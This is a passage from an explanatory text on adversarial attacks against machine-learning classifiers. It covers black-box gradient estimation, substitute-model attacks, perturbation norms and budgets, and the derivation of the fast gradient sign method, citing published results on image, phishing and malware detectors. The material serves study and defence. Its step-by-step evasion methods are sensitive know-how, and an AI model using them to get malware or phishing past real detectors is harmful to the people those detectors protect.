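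*Mitigating Adversarial Gray-Box Attacks Against Phishing Detectors* (2022) argues that real attackers most likely have partial knowledge of the detector. They may know, for example, which features it uses or what type of classifier it is. The term "black-box" also covers attackers with very different chances of success, because some models return a probability for every class, others return only a label, and some give outsiders no output at all. An attacker's options depend largely on how they can get the input gradient g. An attacker who has the parameters can compute it exactly in one backward pass. Others have to estimate it, take it from another model or attack without it.

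### Estimating the gradient from scores

If a model returns probabilities, the attacker can work out the loss J for any input they submit. To see how J depends on one input value, they raise that value slightly, then lower it slightly, and compare:

g_i ≈ [ J(x + h·e_i) − J(x − h·e_i) ] / 2h

Here h is a small step (not the classifier) and e_i is a vector with 1 in position i and 0 elsewhere. This is the method of finite differences. The toy classifier has scores z_A = 2x₁ − x₂ and z_B = x₂. At x = (0.5, 0.2, 0.9) with a step of 0.1, raising x₁ to 0.6 gives a loss of 0.371, and lowering it to 0.4 gives 0.513. The estimated derivative with respect to x₁ is (0.371 − 0.513)/0.2 = −0.71, which matches the true value to two decimal places.

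Estimating a gradient this way takes two queries for every input value. A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 values, so one gradient takes 6,144 queries. For Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier whose inputs have 268,203 values, it takes 536,406. An attack with hundreds of gradient steps would need that many queries at each step. FGSM needs only one gradient and uses only the sign of each entry, so a rough estimate is enough.

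Chen and colleagues avoided computing the full gradient by estimating the slope for 128 randomly chosen input values at a time, adjusting those values and then choosing again. On CIFAR-10 they allowed 1,000 rounds per run, or at most 256,000 queries, and up to nine runs per image to find the best balance between distortion and success. When any wrong label counted as success, the attack fooled the model on every image. The average change was 0.20 and each image took 3.4 minutes, compared with 0.18 and 12 seconds for the white-box version. Against Inception-v3 they searched for a coarse 32 × 32 perturbation and enlarged it to fit the image. This succeeded on 88.9 per cent of images within 1,500 rounds, or about 20 minutes, although the changes were about three times as large as those of the white-box attack. Withholding the parameters meant the attacker needed more time and queries, but it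 gave the model little protection.

Finite differences fail if the model returns only labels. In the toy case, the label is A at both x₁ = 0.6 and x₁ = 0.4, so the estimated slope is zero. But if the attacker keeps lowering x₁, the label switches to B at 0.2, and each further query can halve the interval that contains the switch. The Boundary Attack, which Vassilev and colleagues describe as the first of its kind, uses such information to take a random walk along the boundary between two labels. According to their survey, recent black-box attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

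### Taking the gradient from a substitute

An attacker who sees only labels can also train their own model and attack that, as Biggio and colleagues did with PDF detectors. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) assumes that the attacker has almost no data and uses the target model to label new images.

Their target was a digit classifier that the company MetaMind had trained automatically on 50,000 MNIST images. They could not choose or inspect its architecture, and it returned only labels. They began with 150 images from the MNIST test set, asked the target to label them, and trained a substitute on the answers. They then made one new image from each old one:

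x_new = x + 0.1 · sign(∇F_k(x))

F_k(x) is the substitute's probability for the label k that the target gave to x, and ∇F_k(x) is its gradient with respect to the input. The new image is shifted from x in a direction that changes the substitute's output quickly, so the target's label for it helps locate the target's decision boundary. Random noise images had not worked, probably because they look nothing like digits. Papernot and colleagues sent the new images to the target for labelling, retrained the substitute on the larger set, and repeated the process for six rounds in all.

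The finished substitute classified 81 per cent of test digits correctly, against about 95 per cent for the target. Papernot and colleagues used FGSM on it, with a budget of ε = 0.3, and the target misclassified 84.24 per cent of the resulting images. To check that the attack didn't depend on the similarity between MNIST's training and test images, they trained a second substitute, starting from 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad. The training set doubled in each of six rounds, reaching 6,400 images. This substitute classified 67 per cent of test digits correctly, but the target misclassified 78.72 per cent of the adversarial examples made with it. A substitute evidently needn't be a good classifier, as long as its gradients point in roughly the same directions as the target's.

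The same approach produced error rates of 96.19 per cent on a model hosted by Amazon and 88.94 per cent on one hosted by Google. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, report that 800 queries were enough for these attacks. They saved queries by extending only a fixed number of randomly chosen images in the later rounds, so that the set no longer doubled. (Vassilev and colleagues describe the substitute's training queries as score-based, but Papernot and colleagues used only labels.)

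Partial knowledge, such as knowing the target's architecture, helps the attacker. In a further experiment on a model they had trained themselves, Papernot and colleagues compared nine substitute architectures at ε = 0.4. The substitute with the target's architecture produced examples that fooled the target 75.74 per cent of the time, and the other eight had success rates between 43.48 and 65.95 per cent. Papernot and colleagues call the effect of architecture limited. That seems an understatement given the 32-point spread, but even the worst substitute gave the attacker a good chance. The substitute attack was less successful when Chen and colleagues ran it against their own MNIST network, where FGSM examples, also at ε = 0.4, succeeded only 40.6 per cent of the time.

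Chen and colleagues use the term "no-box" for the setting where an attacker can't query the target at all. The attacker has to train a substitute model on data from elsewhere and hope that its adversarial examples transfer to the target.

### What a defender may keep secret

Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule of cryptography dating from 1883, is to assume that the enemy knows the whole design of a system and to rely only on a small secret such as a key. Carlini and colleagues apply this principle to machine learning. They say that even a black-box threat model, which may hide the parameters from the attacker, should not hide the defence algorithm.

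They set two conditions for a legitimate secret. The defender must be able to replace it efficiently if it leaks, and an attacker must not be able to extract it by querying the system. Random numbers that the model draws afresh for each input meet both conditions, even if the attacker knows their distribution. A single random vector that the defender adds to every output fails the second condition, because the attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the one they received. A model's parameters are a doubtful secret by the same standard, because replacing them means training a new model, and Papernot and colleagues' substitute models show how much of a model's behaviour an attacker can learn from its labels.

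An attacker who knows the defence can design an attack for it, which researchers call an adaptive attack. Running well-known attacks at their default settings is a much weaker test, since their inventors tuned them against older defences. For example, a defence may leave the model as easy to fool as before but spoil the gradients that standard attacks follow. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading conference, and circumvented seven of them with attacks designed for them. Vassilev and colleagues cite later work by Tramèr and others that defeated 13 more defences with attacks adapted to each.

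The underlying issue is who moves first. Suppose a spammer has two ways of disguising a message, and a defender has two filters, each of which stops one disguise and misses the other. If the spammer has to commit first, the defender picks the matching filter and blocks everything. If the defender commits first, the spammer picks the other disguise and nothing is blocked. In general, with R(h, a) as the accuracy of model h under attack a,

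max over h of [ min over a of R(h, a) ] ≤ min over a of [ max over h of R(h, a) ]

The defender moves first on the left-hand side, and the attacker moves first on the right. Testing a new defence only on existing attacks measures something closer to the right-hand side, because the attacks were fixed before the defence was. A deployed model is in the situation on the left, at least until its owner retrains it. The defender can recover part of the difference by tossing a coin for each message to choose the filter, which blocks half of the messages even if the spammer knows about the coin. But a spammer who can send the message twice has a three in four chance of getting it through at least once.

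### Do real attackers compute gradients?

White-box evaluation against an adaptive attacker has become the standard for research on defences, but practitioners are less convinced that it is relevant to their work. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that simple tactics are enough for actual attackers, and that practitioners have therefore given adversarial examples low priority.

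Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms caused by AI systems, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or from anyone computing gradients. They then obtained data from a security company's phishing detector, which had marked thousands of web pages as uncertain in July 2022. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. In a group of 100 that had evaded the detector, the phishers had used old tricks such as cropping, masking or blurring images. Vassilev and colleagues give similar cases from face recognition. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks, including by people who wore masks or held up pictures of someone else. US prosecutors say one man got past the checks by wearing wigs.

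Apruzzese and colleagues also object that researchers study a model on its own, while a real attacker faces a whole system. Facebook's spam detection, for example, has several layers that combine machine learning with other techniques, and the first layers are meant to stop large-scale attacks, including those that need many queries. Researchers also rarely measure the money and labour an attack takes. Of 88 papers on adversarial machine learning from the main security conferences of 2019 to 2021, only three gave a cost in money, and none counted human labour. The number of queries is a poor measure of an attacker's effort. In a 2021 contest to evade phishing detectors, the winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on their own expertise.

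*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the objection for systems that detect network intrusions. Outsiders cannot normally query such a system, let alone read its gradients, and the features of network traffic constrain one another so tightly that many of the changes an attacker calculates cannot be made to real traffic. On this view, most defences against gradient-based attacks have large drawbacks and little benefit.

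The evidence is good on what attackers commonly do but weaker on what they never do. An incident database contains only attacks that somebody noticed and reported, which are unlikely to include perturbations too small to see. The phishing pages were drawn from those the detector was uncertain about, so the sample would have missed any page that an attacker had optimised until the detector confidently passed it. Apruzzese and colleagues concede in their slides, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

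Even if this objection is correct, white-box testing is still useful because it also covers attackers who know less. Someone who has the parameters can run the model privately, get the answer to any query a black-box attacker might make, and train the same substitutes. They can therefore find every perturbation that a black-box attacker could find. If no white-box attacker can succeed within the budget, no black-box attacker can either. However, a model that is safe from black-box attackers today may become vulnerable if its parameters leak. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) similarly treats an attacker without gradients as someone who runs the same search but picks candidate changes at random instead of using the gradient. This attacker searches the same set of possible files, but less efficiently.

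This reply is sound, but it concerns the best possible white-box attack, and an experiment runs a particular one. An attack that follows misleading gradients can fail where one that only queries the model succeeds, so a white-box evaluation should include both kinds. The bound also holds only for attackers with the same goal and the same permitted changes. A phisher who crops a logo, or a fraudster who wears a wig, changes the image far beyond any small limit on pixel changes, and robustness within that limit gives no assurance against either. Apruzzese and colleagues' case is strongest here. They want threat models to include what an attack costs and what it earns, and they see value in defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common. This is sensible advice for an operator with a fixed budget, but a claim about a model's worst-case behaviour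 still needs the white-box test.

### A complete statement, clause by clause

A threat model for a CIFAR-10 classifier might read as follows:

The attacker starts from a test image that the model classifies correctly, and succeeds if the model gives the altered image any wrong label. The attacker knows the architecture, the parameters and every defence, but not the random numbers that the model draws for each input. They may change each of the 3,072 input values by at most 8/255, and must keep every value between 0 and 1. They cannot alter the model or its training data, but they may design the attack after the defender has fixed the model.

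Dong and colleagues exclude the model's errors on unmodified inputs from an untargeted attack's success rate but include them in accuracy under attack. For a normally trained CIFAR-10 model with 92.6 per cent accuracy, a success rate of 50 per cent therefore leaves an accuracy of 46.3 per cent, provided that the attack does not correct any of the original mistakes.

Chen and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 show what happens when the goal or the knowledge changes.

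| Attacker's access | Attack | Any wrong label | Chosen label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Carlini and Wagner | 100% | 100% |
| Scores | ZOO | 100% | 96.8% |
| Substitute | FGSM | 76.1% | 11.5% |
| Substitute | Carlini and Wagner | 25.3% | 5.3% |

The rows are not strictly comparable. FGSM could change each input value by up to 0.4, while the other attacks tried to keep the ℓ2 norm of the change small, and Chen and colleagues attribute FGSM's better results among the substitute attacks to its much larger changes. Within the FGSM row, the success rate depends heavily on the goal. The attack sent 76.1 per cent of images to some wrong class when any would do, but reached a chosen class only 11.5 per cent of the time. Chen and colleagues tried each of the nine wrong labels in turn, so an attack that ignored the chosen label and caused errors at the same 76.1 per cent rate would hit that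 label 8.5 per cent of the time by luck. The actual rate is only slightly higher, so the substitute's gradients gave little control over which wrong class an image ended up in.

Papernot and colleagues' FGSM examples fooled their own MNIST model 22.35 per cent of the time with a budget of ε = 0.25 and 85.22 per cent with ε = 0.5. If the statement left out its last sentence, on the order of play, the makers could test the model on old attacks alone. The seven ICLR defences show that a good result would then mean little. Dong and colleagues tested 16 models against 15 attacks and found that even which of two defences looked more robust could change with the budget or the number of steps they allowed the attack.

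## How is the size of the allowed change set, and what does it leave out?

The limits on change in the sample CIFAR-10 threat model, 8/255 for each of the 3,072 input values and a range from 0 to 1, mark out a set around each image x:

S(x) = { x' : ‖x' − x‖ ≤ ε and 0 ≤ x'_i ≤ 1 for every i }

The attacker may submit any input in this set, but no others. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of robust image classifiers, counts an input as safe only if the model labels every member of its set correctly. The set is too large to check in full. An 8-bit image stores each value as one of 256 levels, and a budget of 8/255 allows up to 17 of them for each value, which makes roughly 10^3,780 possible images. RobustBench therefore reports accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed group of four attacks, which gives an upper estimate of the true figure.

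### What each norm permits

Besides the three norms already introduced, researchers use ℓ0, which counts the values that change at all. (Strictly speaking it is not a norm, because doubling δ leaves it the same.)

| Measure | What ε limits | Typical change to an image |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | The largest change to any value | A faint grain over the whole picture |
| ℓ2 | The Euclidean length | A faint grain, or a stronger mark in a small area |
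| ℓ1 | The sum of all changes | A few strong changes, or many very weak ones |
| ℓ0 | The number of changed values | A few dots of any brightness |

For the toy classifier from the first section, the choice of norm can determine whether an attack fits the budget. The classifier labels (0.5, 0.2, 0.9) as A because x₁ exceeds x₂ by 0.3, and the label becomes B once that lead is gone. The attacker can remove the lead by lowering x₁ and raising x₂ by just over 0.15 each. The size of this change is about 0.15 in the ℓ∞ norm, 0.21 in ℓ2 and 0.3 in ℓ1, and no smaller change works in any of the three norms. With a budget of 0.2, the attacker can therefore change the label under ℓ∞ but not under ℓ2 or ℓ1. Under ℓ0, changing one value is enough.

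For images the gap between the norms is far wider. The squared ℓ2 norm is a sum of d squares, none of them larger than the square of the largest entry, so

‖δ‖₂² = δ₁² + … + δ_d² ≤ d · ‖δ‖∞²

and therefore ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d · ‖δ‖∞. The right-hand limit is reached when every entry has the same size, as in an FGSM perturbation. A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 values, and √3,072 is about 55.4, so a budget of 8/255 in ℓ∞ allows an ℓ2 length of up to 1.74. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, and the same budget allows 12.2.

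*RobustBench* uses budgets of 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 0.5 for ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, and 4/255 for ℓ∞ on ImageNet. Neither CIFAR-10 set contains the other. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, an attacker can change a single value by 127 grey levels, far more than the ℓ∞ limit of 8, but can change only 254 of the image's 3,072 values by 8 levels each, or all of them by about 2.3. A random point in the ℓ∞ set has an ℓ2 length of about 1, twice the ℓ2 budget.

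*Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) uses the norm inequalities to extend its theorems from ℓ2 to ℓ∞ and ℓ1, changing only the radius. The conversion is mathematically sound, but the radius can change by a factor of 55 on CIFAR-10 and 388 on a 224 × 224 image, enough to make an invisible change obvious. The paper excludes ℓ0 because an ℓ0 budget doesn't limit how far a single value can move.

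Two changes can also have nearly the same length but look nothing alike. Turning one colour pixel from black to white has an ℓ2 length of √3, or 1.73, almost the same as changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8 grey levels. *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) cites work by Su and others in which changing one pixel fooled a CIFAR-10 model on most images. Other models resist such changes well. *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026) tested eight classifiers that read marks on ballots, using budgets meant to be imperceptible. The ℓ∞ attacks were the most effective. With an ℓ0 budget of 1, however, six of the eight classifiers withstood one of the attacks on every image, so testing only ℓ0 would have made most of them look safe.

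### The scale of the inputs

The size of the change that a given ε allows depends on how the inputs are scaled. One grey level is 1/255, or 0.0039, if the software scales pixel values to between 0 and 1, but 2/255, or 0.0078, if it scales them to between −1 and 1. More generally, if preprocessing replaces x by (x − m)/s, a limit of ε becomes ε/s.

In the best-known example in the field, Goodfellow and colleagues took a photograph that GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, labelled "panda" with 57.7 per cent confidence. They added an FGSM perturbation with ε = 0.007, and the label became "gibbon" with 99.3 per cent confidence, although the photograph looked the same. According to their caption, 0.007 corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image, or one grey level, after GoogLeNet's conversion to real numbers. It would be 1.8 grey levels on a scale from 0 to 1 but 0.9 on a scale from −1 to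 1, so GoogLeNet's inputs probably had a range about 2 wide. If so, repeating the experiment with 0.007 on a 0-to-1 scale would make the perturbation twice as strong.

Goodfellow and colleagues relate the size of the panda perturbation to image precision. An 8-bit image discards all detail finer than one grey level, so they argue that a classifier has no good reason to respond to a perturbation whose every entry is smaller than that. Saving the altered image can also erase or enlarge such a perturbation. If the original values lie exactly on grey levels, saving rounds each altered value to the nearest level, so a change of less than half a level disappears and one between half a level and one and a half levels becomes a full level. On a 0-to-1 scale, a change of 0.0015 becomes 0 and a change of 0.003 becomes 0.0039.

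The panda perturbation, at 0.9 of a level, would round up to one level, which is about the smallest change to every pixel that an image file can store. This makes it a borderline case for the precision argument. Rounding matters more for attacks that look for the smallest ℓ2 change. The average change of 0.18 that Chen and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 is only 0.8 of a grey level per value if spread evenly. If it is uneven, rounding would erase the weaker parts and strengthen others, so the saved picture might no longer fool the model. An attacker who knows this can search among whole grey levels from the start, so rounding hinders attackers but does not stop them.

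On MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues used a budget of 0.25, or 64 grey levels. They justify it on the grounds that the images are nearly binary, with each pixel roughly meaning "ink" or "no ink". A blank pixel at 0 can rise to 0.25 and an inked one at 1 can fall to 0.75, so the two are still easy to tell apart. They report that people read the altered digits without difficulty. The same budget on a photograph could wipe out most of the shading.

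For CIFAR-10, "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" used 0.1, but on preprocessed images with a standard deviation of about 0.5. The raw pixel values have a standard deviation of about 0.25 on a 0-to-1 scale, so if the preprocessing had only rescaled them, 0.1 would be about 13 grey levels. If it also mixed neighbouring pixels, there is no simple conversion. Either way, comparing this 0.1 directly with the 8/255 of later work does not show that the budget was three times as large.

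### Changes inside the budget that alter the answer

Croce and colleagues took their budgets from earlier work, which had chosen them so that the true label should stay the same under every allowed change. People can test this assumption, called truth proximity, by looking at the pictures.

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for changes to MNIST images that alter what people see without changing the model's answer. Under the error-region definition, such a case is a failure of the model, but the usual corrupted-instance test records it as a success. Their program took a digit, searched the dataset for the closest image of a different digit, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and moved the first image towards the second as far as the size limit allowed. One of the researchers also altered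 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit.

Forty people then labelled the altered digits, mixed with unaltered ones. An attack succeeded if at least 70 per cent of the people agreed on a new label.

| Budget | Altered by program | Altered by hand |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.4 | 37% | 88% |
| ℓ0, about 25 pixels | 55% | – |

None of the unaltered digits received a new label. So a person with an image editor can nearly always turn one digit into another at 0.4, and can do so for about a quarter of the digits at 0.3. This is consistent with the remark that people can read MNIST digits at 0.25, which was about FGSM's noise-like patterns. The allowed change set includes both those patterns and careful redrawing.

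If the digits were perfectly binary, one could object that the original label was still recoverable, because a program could undo any change below 0.5 by turning every value above 0.5 back into ink and the rest back into blank paper. But the 40 people judged what they saw, and if human vision determines the true label, the label had changed. Measuring the change with a norm doesn't show which of these standards is right.

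Even a correct proof of robustness can guarantee a label that people no longer accept. Zhang and others proved that their classifier keeps the test label on at least 87 per cent of MNIST digits under any change of up to 0.4. On the 100 images that Tramèr and colleagues generated by program at this budget, it returned the original label for 96 per cent but matched the human labellers on only 63 per cent. On the 50 made by hand, it matched them on 12 per cent, about the rate of random guessing among ten digits. An undefended network matched the human labels more often than any of the robust ones did, because its output could change more easily.

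Tramèr and colleagues argue that finding an ideal measure of distance is as hard as the original classification task. They call a distance aligned if every image of the same class as x is closer to x than any image of another class. Anyone who had such a distance could classify perfectly by comparing a new image with one labelled example of each class. But alignment is a very strong requirement. A budget only needs the label to stay constant close to x, so the argument does not show that small safe budgets are impossible.

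In their ImageNet example, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple took an ℓ2 change of 19, while random noise of the same length was imperceptible, so ℓ2 length is a poor guide to whether a change alters what an image depicts. But if the image is 224 × 224 and its values run from 0 to 1, 19 is well beyond the 12.2 that a budget of 8/255 allows, and about three times the 6.1 allowed by the ImageNet budget of 4/255.

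The usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 may also be too large. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a model that kept 73.71 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack at this budget, the best result at the time. Three members of the team and GPT-4 then tried to label the 2,629 attacked test images that the model got wrong. They judged 727 of them invalid, meaning that the image no longer clearly showed its labelled class. For 39 per cent of the invalid images, the model and most of the human raters chose the same wrong class. Excluding the invalid images raises the model's accuracy to 79.49 per cent. If people could correctly label every image the model got right, their accuracy on the full attacked set would be about 90 per cent.

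The raters were few and far from independent, and CIFAR-10 images are so small that people misread some of them even without an attack. Still, every rater did at least 21 per cent worse on the attacked images than on the originals. The result also depends on which model the attack targeted. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which images made against robust networks fooled people more easily. A plausible reason is that an ordinary network fails on patterns people ignore, so an attack can succeed without changing what the object looks like to a person. As models improve, images whose true label the attack has changed make up more of the remaining errors, so a budget that was harmless when comparing weak models becomes a problem when the models are strong.

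Another objection to 8/255 is that the changes are too easy to notice. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) found that simple detectors spotted AutoAttack's images almost every time, while other attacks with similar success rates were much harder to detect. This is a fair criticism of AutoAttack as a model of a stealthy attacker, but a weaker one of the budget, because the set at 8/255 also contains every smaller change, and an attacker who knows about the detector can search for images that evade it.

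### Does the attacker need to be subtle?

The argument about detection assumes that attackers want their changes to go unnoticed. Gilmer and colleagues asked which real attackers want this, and sorted attacks by what the attacker is allowed to submit.

| Action space | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input with changes that nobody can detect | None found |
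| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input, changed in any way that keeps its content | A pirated boxing match |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that would look or sound real to a person | An advertisement that triggers a voice assistant |
| Content-constrained input | Anything with the required content or function | Spam, malware |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone |

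The pirate in the boxing example has to start from one particular pay-per-view broadcast because viewers want to see that match. These viewers are on the pirate's side, but in other cases the person looking at the image is neutral or, like a guard beside a face-recognition camera, opposed to the attacker.

Gilmer and colleagues could not find a compelling real case in which an attacker needed to make undetectable changes. Subtlety can help an attacker, for example by making an attack deniable or keeping it in use for longer, but an attacker who fails with an invisible change can make a visible one. In the standard example in the literature, a stop sign is altered to fool a self-driving car, but they point out that knocking the sign over is easier than computing a perturbation and works in any light.

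Even where subtlety matters, a norm measures it badly. If a vertical ink line one pixel wide and 20 pixels tall on a blank page shifts sideways by one pixel, a person would barely notice. But 40 pixel values have changed by 1, so the change has an ℓ∞ norm of 1, an ℓ2 norm of about 6.3 and an ℓ1 norm of 40.

A norm also compares x' with x, but the person or program checking the input has usually never seen x. Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK*, propose a definition that doesn't need the original. They imagine a distinguisher with human-like abilities that sees one input at a time and flags those it takes for attacks. If it flags 30 per cent of adversarial inputs and 10 per cent of ordinary ones, the attack scores 20 points for conspicuousness. A perfectly hidden attack would score 0. On this view, norms are rough stand-ins for the distinguisher. The definition fits the problem better but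 is much harder to use, since nobody can write down human perception as a formula. Fenaux and Kerschbaum think the 2018 criticism "still partially holds", although research has begun to cover non-suspicious and content-constrained inputs.

### The case for norm budgets

Carlini and colleagues, including Goodfellow, accept that norm budgets are "highly limited" and do not match real threats well, but defend them for two reasons. Norm budgets are precise enough for researchers to define robustness and, in principle, compute it. Also, a model that fails against small norm-bounded changes will almost certainly fail against a realistic attacker, though a model that withstands them may fail too. Croce and colleagues likewise call this kind of robustness necessary but not sufficient. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, also treats the norm and radius as modelling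 assumptions rather than a full account of what people see as similar.

Results on rotated images support this concession. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) let the attacker rotate an image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to 3 pixels in each direction. They tried 775 combinations on each image. The table gives accuracy on unaltered images and under the worst combination.

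| Model | Unaltered | Worst rotation and shift |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 99.3% | 26.0% |
| MNIST, trained on ℓ∞ attacks | 98.7% | 1.2% |
| MNIST, trained on rotations and shifts | 99.5% | 97.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 92.6% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10, trained on ℓ∞ attacks | 80.2% | 6.0% |
| CIFAR-10, trained on rotations and shifts | 91.3% | 69.2% |

Training against ℓ∞ attacks gave almost no protection against rotations and shifts on CIFAR-10, and it made the MNIST model much more vulnerable to them. The models in the rotation rows had trained on the worst of ten random transformations of each image. Gradient attacks also worked less well than random search. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 model, 200 gradient steps left accuracy at 62.7 per cent, while ten random tries lowered it to 20.1 per cent. Engstrom and colleagues explain that the loss, as a function of angle and shift,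 has many low peaks where a gradient method gets stuck. These results don't refute Carlini and colleagues, who cite the paper, but they do mean that a good score within a norm budget is very weak evidence of robustness to changes outside it.

Norm budgets are also poorly suited to adversarial patches. Brown and colleagues designed a printed sticker to make classifiers label images "toaster". They optimised it over many photographs, positions, sizes and angles, so the attacker need not know the scene in advance. One network classified a banana on a table as "banana" with 97 per cent confidence, and as "toaster" with 99 per cent once the sticker was placed on the table. Suppose a sticker covers 5 per cent of a 224 × 224 image and changes each value there by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The ℓ2 norm is then about 43, and the ℓ∞ norm is 0.5. An ℓ∞ budget large enough to include this sticker would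 be useless, because it would also let an attacker turn every picture into the same uniform grey. A budget for stickers has to limit area and position. *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) does this by using one or two plain black or white stickers, in the same place on every traffic sign.

As Brown and colleagues point out, many systems run without anyone checking each input, and a passer-by might take the sticker for art.

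Malware casts doubt on the second half of the defence, the claim that a model which fails within a norm budget will fail in practice. That claim holds if the real attacker can make the small changes too. The boxing pirate can, at least roughly. A malware author may not be able to, because a detector works from a list of features computed from the program, and many such lists don't match any working program. Removing one imported function from a program, or one object from a PDF, is a tiny change that may break the file. Adding a large block of unused data doesn't change what the program does, but it may shift many features at once. *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) notes that attackers cannot in general turn a chosen list of features back into a program, and that valid edits to a program have side effects on its features.

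*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) puts conditions on the program itself. The modified program must pass automated tests that its behaviour is unchanged, look plausible to a human analyst, and retain the attacker's additions after any preprocessing that might remove them. Adding rules about features to a norm bound is not an adequate substitute for these conditions. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) notes that even attacks that respect some of the dependencies between features cannot guarantee that any real malware has those features.

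A detector might fail at a small ε only on inputs that no attacker could produce, and such a failure would threaten no one. Carlini and colleagues allow for this when they say that changes to malware may not need to be small, as long as the program keeps its harmful behaviour and evades detection. Their defence of norm budgets is strongest for images that an attacker can edit pixel by pixel, which is also the setting of most of the research.

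## How is the fast gradient sign method derived?

Suppose an attacker knows a model completely, will accept any wrong label, and may change each input value by at most ε. FGSM does not search for a wrong label directly, because labels change in jumps. It tries to raise the loss J, which changes smoothly:

maximise J(x + δ, y) subject to |δ_i| ≤ ε for every i

If J is below ln 2, or 0.69, the correct label y has a probability above one half and the model is right. With ten classes, a loss above ln 10, or 2.30, guarantees an error, because the correct label then has a probability below one tenth and some other label must have more. Between these two values, the model may be right or wrong. Szegedy and colleagues had fixed the outcome and searched for the smallest change that produced it, whereas FGSM fixes the size of the change and is designed to increase J as much as possible.

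### From the worst case to a sign

For a neural network, no formula gives the solution, since J can rise and fall in complicated ways within the allowed set. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore replaced J near x by its first-order Taylor approximation, a step known as linearisation:

J(x + δ, y) ≈ J(x, y) + g·δ

The first term on the right does not depend on δ, so the attacker only has to maximise the second:

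g·δ = g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_dδ_d

Each δ_i appears in just one term of this sum, and the ℓ∞ budget limits each δ_i separately. The attacker can therefore choose every entry without regard to the others. If g_i is positive, the term g_iδ_i is largest at δ_i = ε. If g_i is negative, it is largest at δ_i = −ε. Either way the term equals ε|g_i|. Putting the entries together gives

δ = ε sign(g)

and a predicted increase in the loss of ε(|g₁| + … + |g_d|), which is ε‖g‖₁.

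The sizes of the derivatives affect the predicted increase in the loss but not the step. An input value with a derivative of 0.001 moves as far as one with a derivative of 1, because the ℓ∞ budget lets every entry move by up to ε regardless of how far the others move. Multiplying the loss by a positive constant doesn't change the step either.

The 2014 paper misleadingly describes the linearisation as "around the current value of θ", where θ stands for the model's parameters. A linear approximation in θ would estimate how the loss responds to new parameters, which an evasion attacker cannot change, and it would not contain δ. The approximation has to be in x, with θ held fixed. *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2018), which Goodfellow co-wrote, correctly describes a linearisation near the input. But its printed formula,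 x' = x + εg, omits the sign function. Without that function, ε would no longer limit the change to each value, and an input that the model classifies with near-certainty would hardly move, because its gradient is close to zero.

*Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) proves that the FGSM step, which maximizes the linear approximation of the loss, reaches the true maximum up to an error of order ε², so halving a small budget cuts the error to about a quarter. This result holds for small budgets and smooth losses, and the error at the budgets researchers use on networks has to be measured by experiment.

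*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) describes the exact solution instead. Under an ℓ∞ budget it satisfies

δ = ε sign(∇J(x + δ))

Here ∇J(x + δ) is the gradient at the changed input, so δ appears on both sides of the equation and the attacker cannot compute it directly. FGSM sets δ to zero on the right-hand side, which gives the gradient at x, and evaluates that side once. If the loss peaks inside the allowed set, the gradient at the peak is zero, so the equation fails there unless δ is also zero. A local maximum that is not the global maximum can also satisfy the equation.

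### Dual norms and the other budgets

Hölder's inequality confirms the result without going through the entries one at a time. It states that

g·δ ≤ ‖g‖₁ · ‖δ‖∞

so no perturbation within the budget can have a predicted gain above ε‖g‖₁, and ε sign(g) attains exactly that. Chan (2020), in *Lecture 35 Max-Loss Attacks and Regularized Attacks*, proves the result this way for a linear classifier and then carries it over to networks by linearising the loss.

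The same inequality holds for other pairs of norms. For any p and q with 1/p + 1/q = 1,

g·δ ≤ ‖g‖_q · ‖δ‖_p

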